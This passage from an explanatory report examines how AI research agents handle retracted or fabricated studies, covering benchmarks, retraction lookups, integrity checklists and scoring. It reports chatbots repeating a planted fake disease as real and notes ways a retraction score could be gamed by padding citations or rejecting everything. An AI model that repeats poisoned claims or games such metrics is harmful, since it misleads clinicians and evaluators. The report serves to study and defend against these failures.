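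Futurism reports that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were describing bixonimania as real within weeks. Peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake studies. This case is closer to real fraud in one respect, because nobody had published anything saying the condition didn't exist. But chatbots are unusually likely to fail a test that uses a new disease name, since almost everything written about it came from the team. These chatbots are also more than two years old, and the reports don't give a failure rate.

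### Experiments with real retracted papers

The earlier tests with real retracted papers, such as those by Thelwall, Labenbacher and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues, mostly measured whether AI tools would notice the retraction. None compared an agent's conclusions with and without a retracted paper.

The soy-label answer that McIntosh and Agrawal published comes closer, because ChatGPT recommended a retracted study as evidence. But we don't know what ChatGPT would have concluded without that study.

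Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing data. They could give an agent the trials from one of the systematic reviews in the VITALITY study, once with the retracted trials and once without, and compare its conclusions to see how much the retracted trials mattered. As with the meta-analyses themselves, they could also remove a sound trial of similar size for comparison.

The retractions would need to be recent, because a model may already have learned an older paper's finding in training. Gracia estimates that the training collection peS2o contains 48% of the retracted health and biology papers that the study searched for.

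### What agents leave out when there is no fraud

Agents often reach incomplete conclusions even from sound studies, so a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that a fraudulent paper misled them. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from 422 published meta-analyses and a collection of 140,585 articles. It tested AI systems on 86 of the meta-analyses, checking whether each system found the studies the human reviewers had included and whether its report listed them.

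The best search tool retrieved 91.7% of the correct studies among its top 200 results, but when three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4) wrote reports from those results, the reports included only 48% to 51% of the correct studies. Two research agents that ran their own searches included about 30% and 27%. Roughly three-quarters of the studies these systems listed were correct, so they omitted correct studies much more often than they included incorrect ones.

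Better search results hardly helped. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the correct studies, it still listed just 48.0% of them. When the correct studies were at the top of a longer list, GPT-5.4 included 48.6% of them, whereas taking the first 12 results would have included 74.4%.

Some of these omissions may have occurred because the models tend to write short reports. The three models listed about 10 to 13 articles per report, while the human reviews listed an average of 19.5 articles that the benchmark could match. The models also worked from titles and abstracts, which don't always show whether a study meets the criteria.

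Leaving out sound studies can make a fabricated trial more influential. In the earlier example of four sound trials and one fabricated trial, omitting two of the sound ones would lower the fixed-effect risk ratio from 0.73 to 0.64. An agent might instead omit the fabricated trial. *MetaSyn* doesn't show whether an agent is more likely to omit sound studies or false ones when it has both.

At least one system, *AutoSynthesis*, did better. The studies it selected agreed substantially with those in a human meta-analysis, although it added three others, one of them on a different question. That comparison covers a single meta-analysis, so it is much weaker evidence than one covering 86.

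*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' conclusions with those of more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews. The agents had no access to the reviews and had to work from other sources. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the accuracy of an agent's statements with how much of the review's conclusion they cover. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. The scoring is strict, since it penalizes true statements that the review doesn't support, but the result still suggests that agents miss a lot even without planted fraud.

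### Does bias build up from one stage to the next?

Chauhan argues that AI research systems amplify the existing shortage of negative results in the literature. Retrieval, writing and automated review each tend to favour positive findings, even when no step involves fraud or an invented fact. A system asked for ways to improve self-control, for example, might retrieve many positive studies of "ego depletion", the idea that willpower runs out with use, and miss the large replication that found little support for it.

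Chauhan measures the starting bias with the "null result gap". This is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate:

null result gap = share presented as successful − share that hold up

For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, which gives a gap of 0.56. The estimated gap is 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. All three estimates are rough. The 36% comes from one project that repeated 100 studies, and a failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false.

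Chauhan's three factors for retrieval, writing and automated review multiply to an "amplification index" of 2.18. A few lines later, the paper uses the same symbol for a different quantity, the index multiplied by the psychology gap:

0.56 × 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 1.22

The 2.18 is a multiplier, while the 1.22 is supposed to represent the enlarged gap. A reader, or an agent extracting numbers, could easily quote one as the other. Chauhan says that neither is a probability and that a value above 1 means the system has little pressure left to represent failures. But a gap between two shares can't be larger than 1, so a gap of 0.56 could grow to at most about 1.8 times its size. If 36% of the hypotheses still held up and the system presented every one as successful, the gap would be 0.64, only 1.14 times its original size.

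The three factors are assumptions drawn from research on related problems. Chauhan derives the retrieval factor from a finding that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. The null result gap already covers this publication bias, so the calculation partly counts it twice. The factor for automated review comes from studies of how language models judge text, including their preference for whichever answer comes first.

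Chauhan shows that lower factors still amplify bias. Setting all three to 1.1 gives 1.33. But the definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so the model can't represent a stage that reduces bias.

Zhu's timing results suggest that some stages of research reduce the effect of false evidence. The false conclusion appeared in reports less than half as often when the agent saw the documents at the start as when it saw them just before writing. If research after the first search always amplified errors, early exposure would have been more harmful.

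## What should an agent do with a retracted or suspect study?

An agent should leave a retracted study out of its evidence and tell the reader it has done so. Suspect studies that no journal has retracted are harder, because keeping one may mislead the reader and excluding it may throw away honest work. Human reviewers exclude a study if they have serious concerns about it, and show the results with and without it if their concerns are milder. An agent can follow the same rules, but it should describe the problems it found without accusing anyone of fraud.

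### Looking up a retraction

The simplest lookup starts with the paper's DOI. Crossref, a non-profit that registers DOIs for publishers, acquired the Retraction Watch database in September 2023 and made it public. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation, an agent can query Crossref's online service or download the whole database, which Retraction Watch updates every working day.

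The agent needs publishers' reports as well as Retraction Watch's list. By 2023, publishers had reported about 14,000 retractions to Crossref, and Retraction Watch had collected about 43,000. Allowing for overlap, the total was around 50,000, according to EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023). Going by these rounded figures, about 7,000 retractions were only in the publishers' reports. Crossref now includes both sets in its online service and labels each entry with its source.

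A tool that checks only one source can miss a retraction. *Retracted articles* (2026), a post on the forum of the reference manager Zotero, describes an article that its publisher had marked as retracted in Crossref on 1 December 2025. Four months later, Zotero still showed no warning. The user who wrote the post suspected that Zotero checks only the Retraction Watch list.

An agent can also miss a retraction by looking at the wrong record. Publishers report a retraction in the record for the notice, which has its own DOI. Crossref then has to connect the notice to the paper, as Crossref's *Crossmark registering updates* explains. The agent should look for notices that point to the paper's DOI, and not rely on the publisher's original record for the paper.

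Once the agent finds an entry, it should check the type of notice, because the Retraction Watch list also contains some corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements. When the open database OpenAlex first used the data, it wrongly marked about 2,300 works as retracted that had only a correction or an expression of concern. The error lasted from December 2023 to March 2024, according to a notice to OpenAlex users, *Retractions data update* (Portenoy, 2024).

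The list also gives reasons for each retraction. An agent should report the reason but shouldn't use it to decide whether to keep the study. Cochrane excludes retracted studies from its reviews whatever the stated reason, because the notice may be incomplete. This rule will sometimes discard sound data, such as a genuine trial that a journal retracted only for lacking ethical approval. But to keep such a trial, an agent would have to trust that the notice gave every reason.

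The agent should then remove the study from its evidence and redo any conclusion that relied on it, including those taken from reviews that pooled the study. If the answer still needs to cite the study, Tay recommends using ordinary software to add the retraction label, because a language model may leave it out.

The last step is to check every reference again before issuing the report. University of Cincinnati Libraries' *Tips to filter out retracted articles from systematic reviews* describes a routine in which human reviewers check for retractions at the outset, before extracting data and before submitting the manuscript. An agent might take only ten minutes, and few papers will be retracted in that time, so its final check is more useful for catching papers that entered the draft late, such as a reference that the model supplied from its training.

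### Copies, missing identifiers and other hard cases

Better labels on papers would make some lookups unnecessary. In its voluntary recommendations, *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), the US standards body NISO advises publishers to put "RETRACTED:" before the title, watermark the PDF, print the retraction date on its first page, and link the paper to a free-to-read retraction notice. The colon helps software distinguish a retracted paper from one with a title such as "Retracted Teeth".

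An uploaded PDF may have been saved before the paper was labeled as retracted, so the agent should extract the DOI from the file and look it up even if the file shows no sign of a retraction. The agent should also search the text for "RETRACTED:", although this search may miss a watermark stored as an image.

For a preprint, the agent has to find the journal version and look up its DOI. NISO recommends that publishers consider telling preprint servers about a retraction, but publishers don't always know where copies are, and each server decides what to do. The agent can search by title and authors, though this may fail if the title changed before publication.

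Some retracted papers have no identifier to look up. In the Retraction Watch list, a missing DOI may appear as a blank or as "unavailable", and a missing PubMed number as 0. A program that treats 0 as a real PubMed number could match a paper without one to every row containing 0 and report it as retracted. The agent should instead compare titles, authors and dates. If only the title matches, a person should confirm that it is the same paper. Inera's *Introducing enhanced retraction detection, including matching against the Retraction Watch database* describes a commercial reference checker that also looks for signs of retraction in a paper's updated title.

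Journals sometimes retract a paper and publish a corrected version, as happened with the PREDIMED diet trial. The agent should exclude the original and use the replacement. This is easy if the replacement has a new DOI, but NISO also allows a journal to publish it as a new version under the old DOI. A lookup by DOI could then lead the agent to reject the corrected paper, so the agent has to read the notice and check which version it has.

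Expressions of concern are easier to miss than retractions. Crossref warns that the Retraction Watch data cover them less fully, and publishers don't usually watermark the paper or change its title, so the agent may have to open the publisher's page to find one. Whether the notice is temporary or permanent, the agent can report the results with and without the study. Cochrane's flowchart for reviewers includes this test for retracted studies and advises considering it for studies with an expression of concern.

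If the lookup finds nothing, the agent should report that it found no notice as of the date of the lookup, not that the paper is sound. NISO warns that people and software may take a missing label to mean there are no concerns. If a journal has closed and nobody has taken responsibility for it, there may be no way to publish a notice.

### What literature tools do now

Several companies described their handling of retractions to MIT Technology Review in 2025. Consensus had begun combining retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. Elicit removed papers that OpenAlex marked as retracted, so a mistake like OpenAlex's in early 2024 would make it drop papers that hadn't been retracted. Elicit was still adding other sources. Ai2 said that its tool didn't automatically detect or remove retracted papers. All three may have changed their systems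 since.

Tay reports that Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant leave retracted papers out of their results, and recommends this as the default. Tay suspects that some other tools rank retracted papers lower without removing them. SciSpace and scite's assistant, for example, used one obscure retracted paper only after repeated attempts to make them find it. Silent removal protects readers who have never heard of a retracted paper, but a doctor who already believes its result won't learn that the journal retracted it. Adding a short list of excluded papers would be better.

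Zotero has flagged retracted papers in users' libraries since 2019. University of Cincinnati Libraries describe a routine in which researchers put references into Zotero first and then into Covidence, a program for screening studies for systematic reviews. This works well for researchers who follow each step, but a research agent that retrieves papers directly would miss Zotero's warning.

### When the retraction comes after the report

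A report can be correct when the agent issues it and become unreliable a year later. Cochrane's published reviews have the same problem, so it now tags retracted papers in CENTRAL, its database of trials, and matches them to the studies in its reviews. Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them* reports that the matching turned up many cases.

When Cochrane finds a retracted study in a review, it adds a note for readers and asks the review's authors to work out how much the study matters. If the editors lose confidence in the conclusions, they may retract the review. The people who developed this process couldn't agree on a threshold for retraction. Some thought a review should be retracted if 15% of its data came from a retracted study, others would have required more than 50%, and others thought that this alone would rarely justify retraction.

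Review authors can't simply delete a retracted or suspect study and republish. Removing it may change the statistics, the certainty of the evidence and the wording throughout. A new publication date would also suggest that they had searched for new trials. An agent can redo the analysis much faster, but a new date on its report could mislead readers in the same way. It should give separate dates for its literature search and its latest retraction check.

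Correcting an old report requires a record of which conclusions depended on the retracted paper. Rasheed and colleagues argue that agents should store a link between each important claim and the specific evidence for it. If the doctor's agent had stored such links, the company running it could trace a retraction of the invented knee-pain trial to the phrase "mixed but promising" and send the doctor a correction. The company couldn't correct copies that the doctor had already pasted into patients' notes.

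### How human reviewers handle doubts about unretracted trials

In 2021, Cochrane adopted a policy for what it calls problematic studies. *When beauty is but skin deep* (2021), a Cochrane editorial, defines these as studies with "serious questions about the trustworthiness of the data or findings", whether or not a journal has retracted them. Cochrane Canada's *Why systematic reviewers should lead the charge for research integrity* explains that reviewers should not include such a study or let it contribute to the results.

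The policy did not specify how to identify a problematic study. INSPECT-SR, the 21-question checklist that the INSPECT-AI tool partly automates, is meant to provide a method for randomised trials. Its four parts cover the trial's results (eleven questions), its conduct (five), journal notices (three), and its text and figures (two).

A "yes" to any question means a possible problem, but no set number of these makes a trial untrustworthy. Reviewers rate their concerns about each part, and then about the whole trial, as none, some or serious. The overall rating should be at least as severe as the worst rating for any part. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people assess each trial independently and contact its authors about anything unclear. Reviewers exclude trials that raise serious concerns. They put those that raise some concerns into a sensitivity analysis, which compares the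 results with and without them.

The developers started with 76 possible checks and narrowed them to 69. They then surveyed experts and likely users in two rounds, with 148 people in the first and 134 in the second. A check passed if at least 80% of the second group rated its usefulness 7 or higher out of 9. Twenty-nine checks passed, and 21 remained after online meetings.

Forty people then tried a draft of the checklist on real trials. They took a median of 45 minutes per trial, and 37 of them thought their judgements were reasonable. At that speed, two people who each assessed the same 20 trials would need about 30 hours in total. An agent that did the routine lookups and arithmetic could save much of that time.

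The user test didn't measure how often the checklist gives the right answer, so its error rate is unknown. Wilkinson and colleagues reasonably warn against testing it by whether it picks out retracted trials, because journals' decisions to retract are partly arbitrary. The checklist may raise false alarms. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, the team applied an earlier, longer list to 95 trials and had concerns about roughly one in three. The team acknowledged that it may have been too sceptical in some cases, because many of the checks were hard to perform.

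### Exclude, compare, reduce the weight or ask

Excluding a suspect study is the only option that gives false data no influence. Waiting for a retraction can let a suspect study influence medical guidance. NICE, which issues treatment guidance in England, reversed a recommendation on a device called the fetal pillow after a journal retracted a trial of it. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the trial appeared to contain statistical anomalies, some of them in the abstract, so an earlier check might have kept it out of the guidance.

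Excluding suspect studies also removes some honest ones. In *Identifying and managing problematic trials*, an integrity checklist led reviewers to exclude more than 40% of the studies. The reviewers also used a milder form of exclusion, listing trials with open questions as "awaiting classification" until someone could clarify them. Weeks and colleagues did the same with doubtful trials in the pregnancy reviews, and formally excluded only the retracted ones. This keeps doubtful data out of the result without a final judgment on the authors, and an agent could easily do it too.

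Showing the results with and without the suspect trial lets readers see whether the doubt matters. If the conclusion stays the same, nobody needs to settle whether the trial is genuine. But a reader who wants the treatment to work can choose the more hopeful result. The comparison also becomes unwieldy with several suspect trials, since five trials can be included or left out in 32 combinations. INSPECT-SR avoids this by comparing two results, one from the trials with no concerns and one that adds all those with some concerns.

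Showing the results both with and without a suspect study is more honest than reducing the study's weight. In the earlier example of four honest trials and one fabricated one, the risk ratio is 0.95 without the fabricated trial and 0.73 with it. Halving that trial's weight gives 0.82, which would be wrong whether the trial were fake or genuine. Reducing the weight does avoid a sudden change in the conclusion when a trial barely crosses a threshold of suspicion, but nobody knows how large the reduction should be, and an agent that summarises studies in prose has no explicit weights to adjust.

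Asking a person makes sense when a suspect trial would change the answer and the evidence against it is unclear. A person can write to the authors or ask a journal to investigate, and can be held responsible for the decision. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), which also covers three other organisations, makes the people who produce a synthesis ultimately responsible for it, including the decision to use AI. But people are slow, and a busy doctor may accept the agent's suggestion without checking it, so the agent should ask about only a few studies and give the exact numbers and page for each problem.

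### The harm of a false accusation

*When beauty is but skin deep* lists several harms from wrongly treating a genuine study as problematic. The review may reach the wrong conclusion, the authors' reputations may suffer, and there may be legal consequences. It is also unfair to patients who took part in research that reviewers then disregard.

An agent that finds a problem in a paper should report only what it found, for example that a mean of 3.22 is impossible for 53 whole-number scores. It should add that a typing error or an unreported dropout could explain this. It should not say that the trial appears to be fabricated, because the arithmetic can't establish that. Most papers are honest, so even an accurate check for fraud can flag mostly honest papers, and an agent could repeat the same false accusation to thousands of users before anyone corrected it.

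The agent should be just as careful with its wording when it excludes a study. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that concerns about a trial are not an accusation of misconduct, since an honest error can also make its results unusable. A reviewer can leave the trial out without knowing whether the cause was misconduct or error.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Suppose the doctor's agent has the four genuine trials of the herbal extract and the invented one. The table gives a reasonable response to the invented trial, depending on the evidence. The table is based on INSPECT-SR's rules, and nobody has tested its responses in an agent.

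| What the agent finds | What it does with the trial |
|---|---|
| One p-value that doesn't match its test statistic | Keeps it and notes the mismatch |
| Late registration and two impossible means, with the sample sizes confirmed | Bases the main answer on the other four trials and shows how adding this one would change it |
| An expression of concern | Does the same and links to the notice |
| A table of results identical to one in a trial of a different drug, plus several impossible means | Leaves it out, gives the reasons and asks a person to confirm |
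| A retraction | Leaves it out and links to the notice |

In the second case, the agent could write that four trials found little effect, and that a fifth reported that pain fell by half, but two of its averages are impossible for its stated number of patients. The doctor would learn what the fifth trial reported and why the agent didn't rely on it.

In every case except the first, the main answer is that the extract has little effect. The agent loses little by being this cautious because it has four other trials. If the suspect trial were the only one, setting it aside would leave no evidence, and the agent should report that no reliable trial exists, which is different from reporting that the extract doesn't work.

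The agent should run the same checks on all five trials, not only the one with the surprising result. Honest errors are common, so it would probably find some in the other four too. If it checked only surprising results, it would tend to discard evidence against whatever most studies had found.

### How to score an agent

Chauhan proposes a "retraction-aware score" for AI research systems:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / max(1, citations that support a claim)

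The "max" term prevents division by zero when a report has no supporting citations. Citing a retracted paper to discuss its retraction doesn't lower the score. A report with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, scores 1 − 2/40, or 0.95.

Chauhan's score is easy to calculate from Crossref and Retraction Watch data, and it would give developers a reason to add a retraction check. But as the table shows, developers can easily improve the score without making the report any more reliable.

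| Report | Score |
|---|---|
| 40 supporting citations, two of them retracted and unflagged | 0.95 |
| The same report with 60 more sound supporting citations | 0.98 |
| 40 supporting citations, two of them fabricated but not retracted | 1.00 |
| No supporting citations | 1.00 |

Chauhan counts only citations that support a claim, to stop systems from padding the list with irrelevant references. The second row shows that padding still works if the extra references support even a minor claim. The score also weights all citations equally. A report would get 0.975 if one of its 40 supporting citations was retracted, whether that paper supplied a background fact or the entire conclusion.

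Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature may often score about 0.998 without checking anything, because retractions are so rare. The score is therefore most informative, in Chauhan's view, for questions on which retracted papers are concentrated. Chauhan suggests that a stronger version could distinguish between relying on a retracted paper, mentioning it neutrally and explaining why nobody should use it.

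A better test would measure the effect on the agent's conclusion, using the with-and-without comparison suggested earlier for retracted trials, so that padding would be useless. To include fraud that no journal has flagged, researchers could use trials retracted after a certain date and give the agent only the papers and retraction data available before then. The agent would need to run without live web access, and its model's training data would also need to end before that date.

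The test would also need honest trials, and it should count how many the agent wrongly discards or describes as fraudulent. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Choosing the trials would be the hardest part, since a retraction doesn't prove fabrication and an unretracted trial isn't necessarily sound. The fabricated examples should come from cases where an investigation established that the data were false, and the honest ones from trials whose patient records an independent reviewer has checked.
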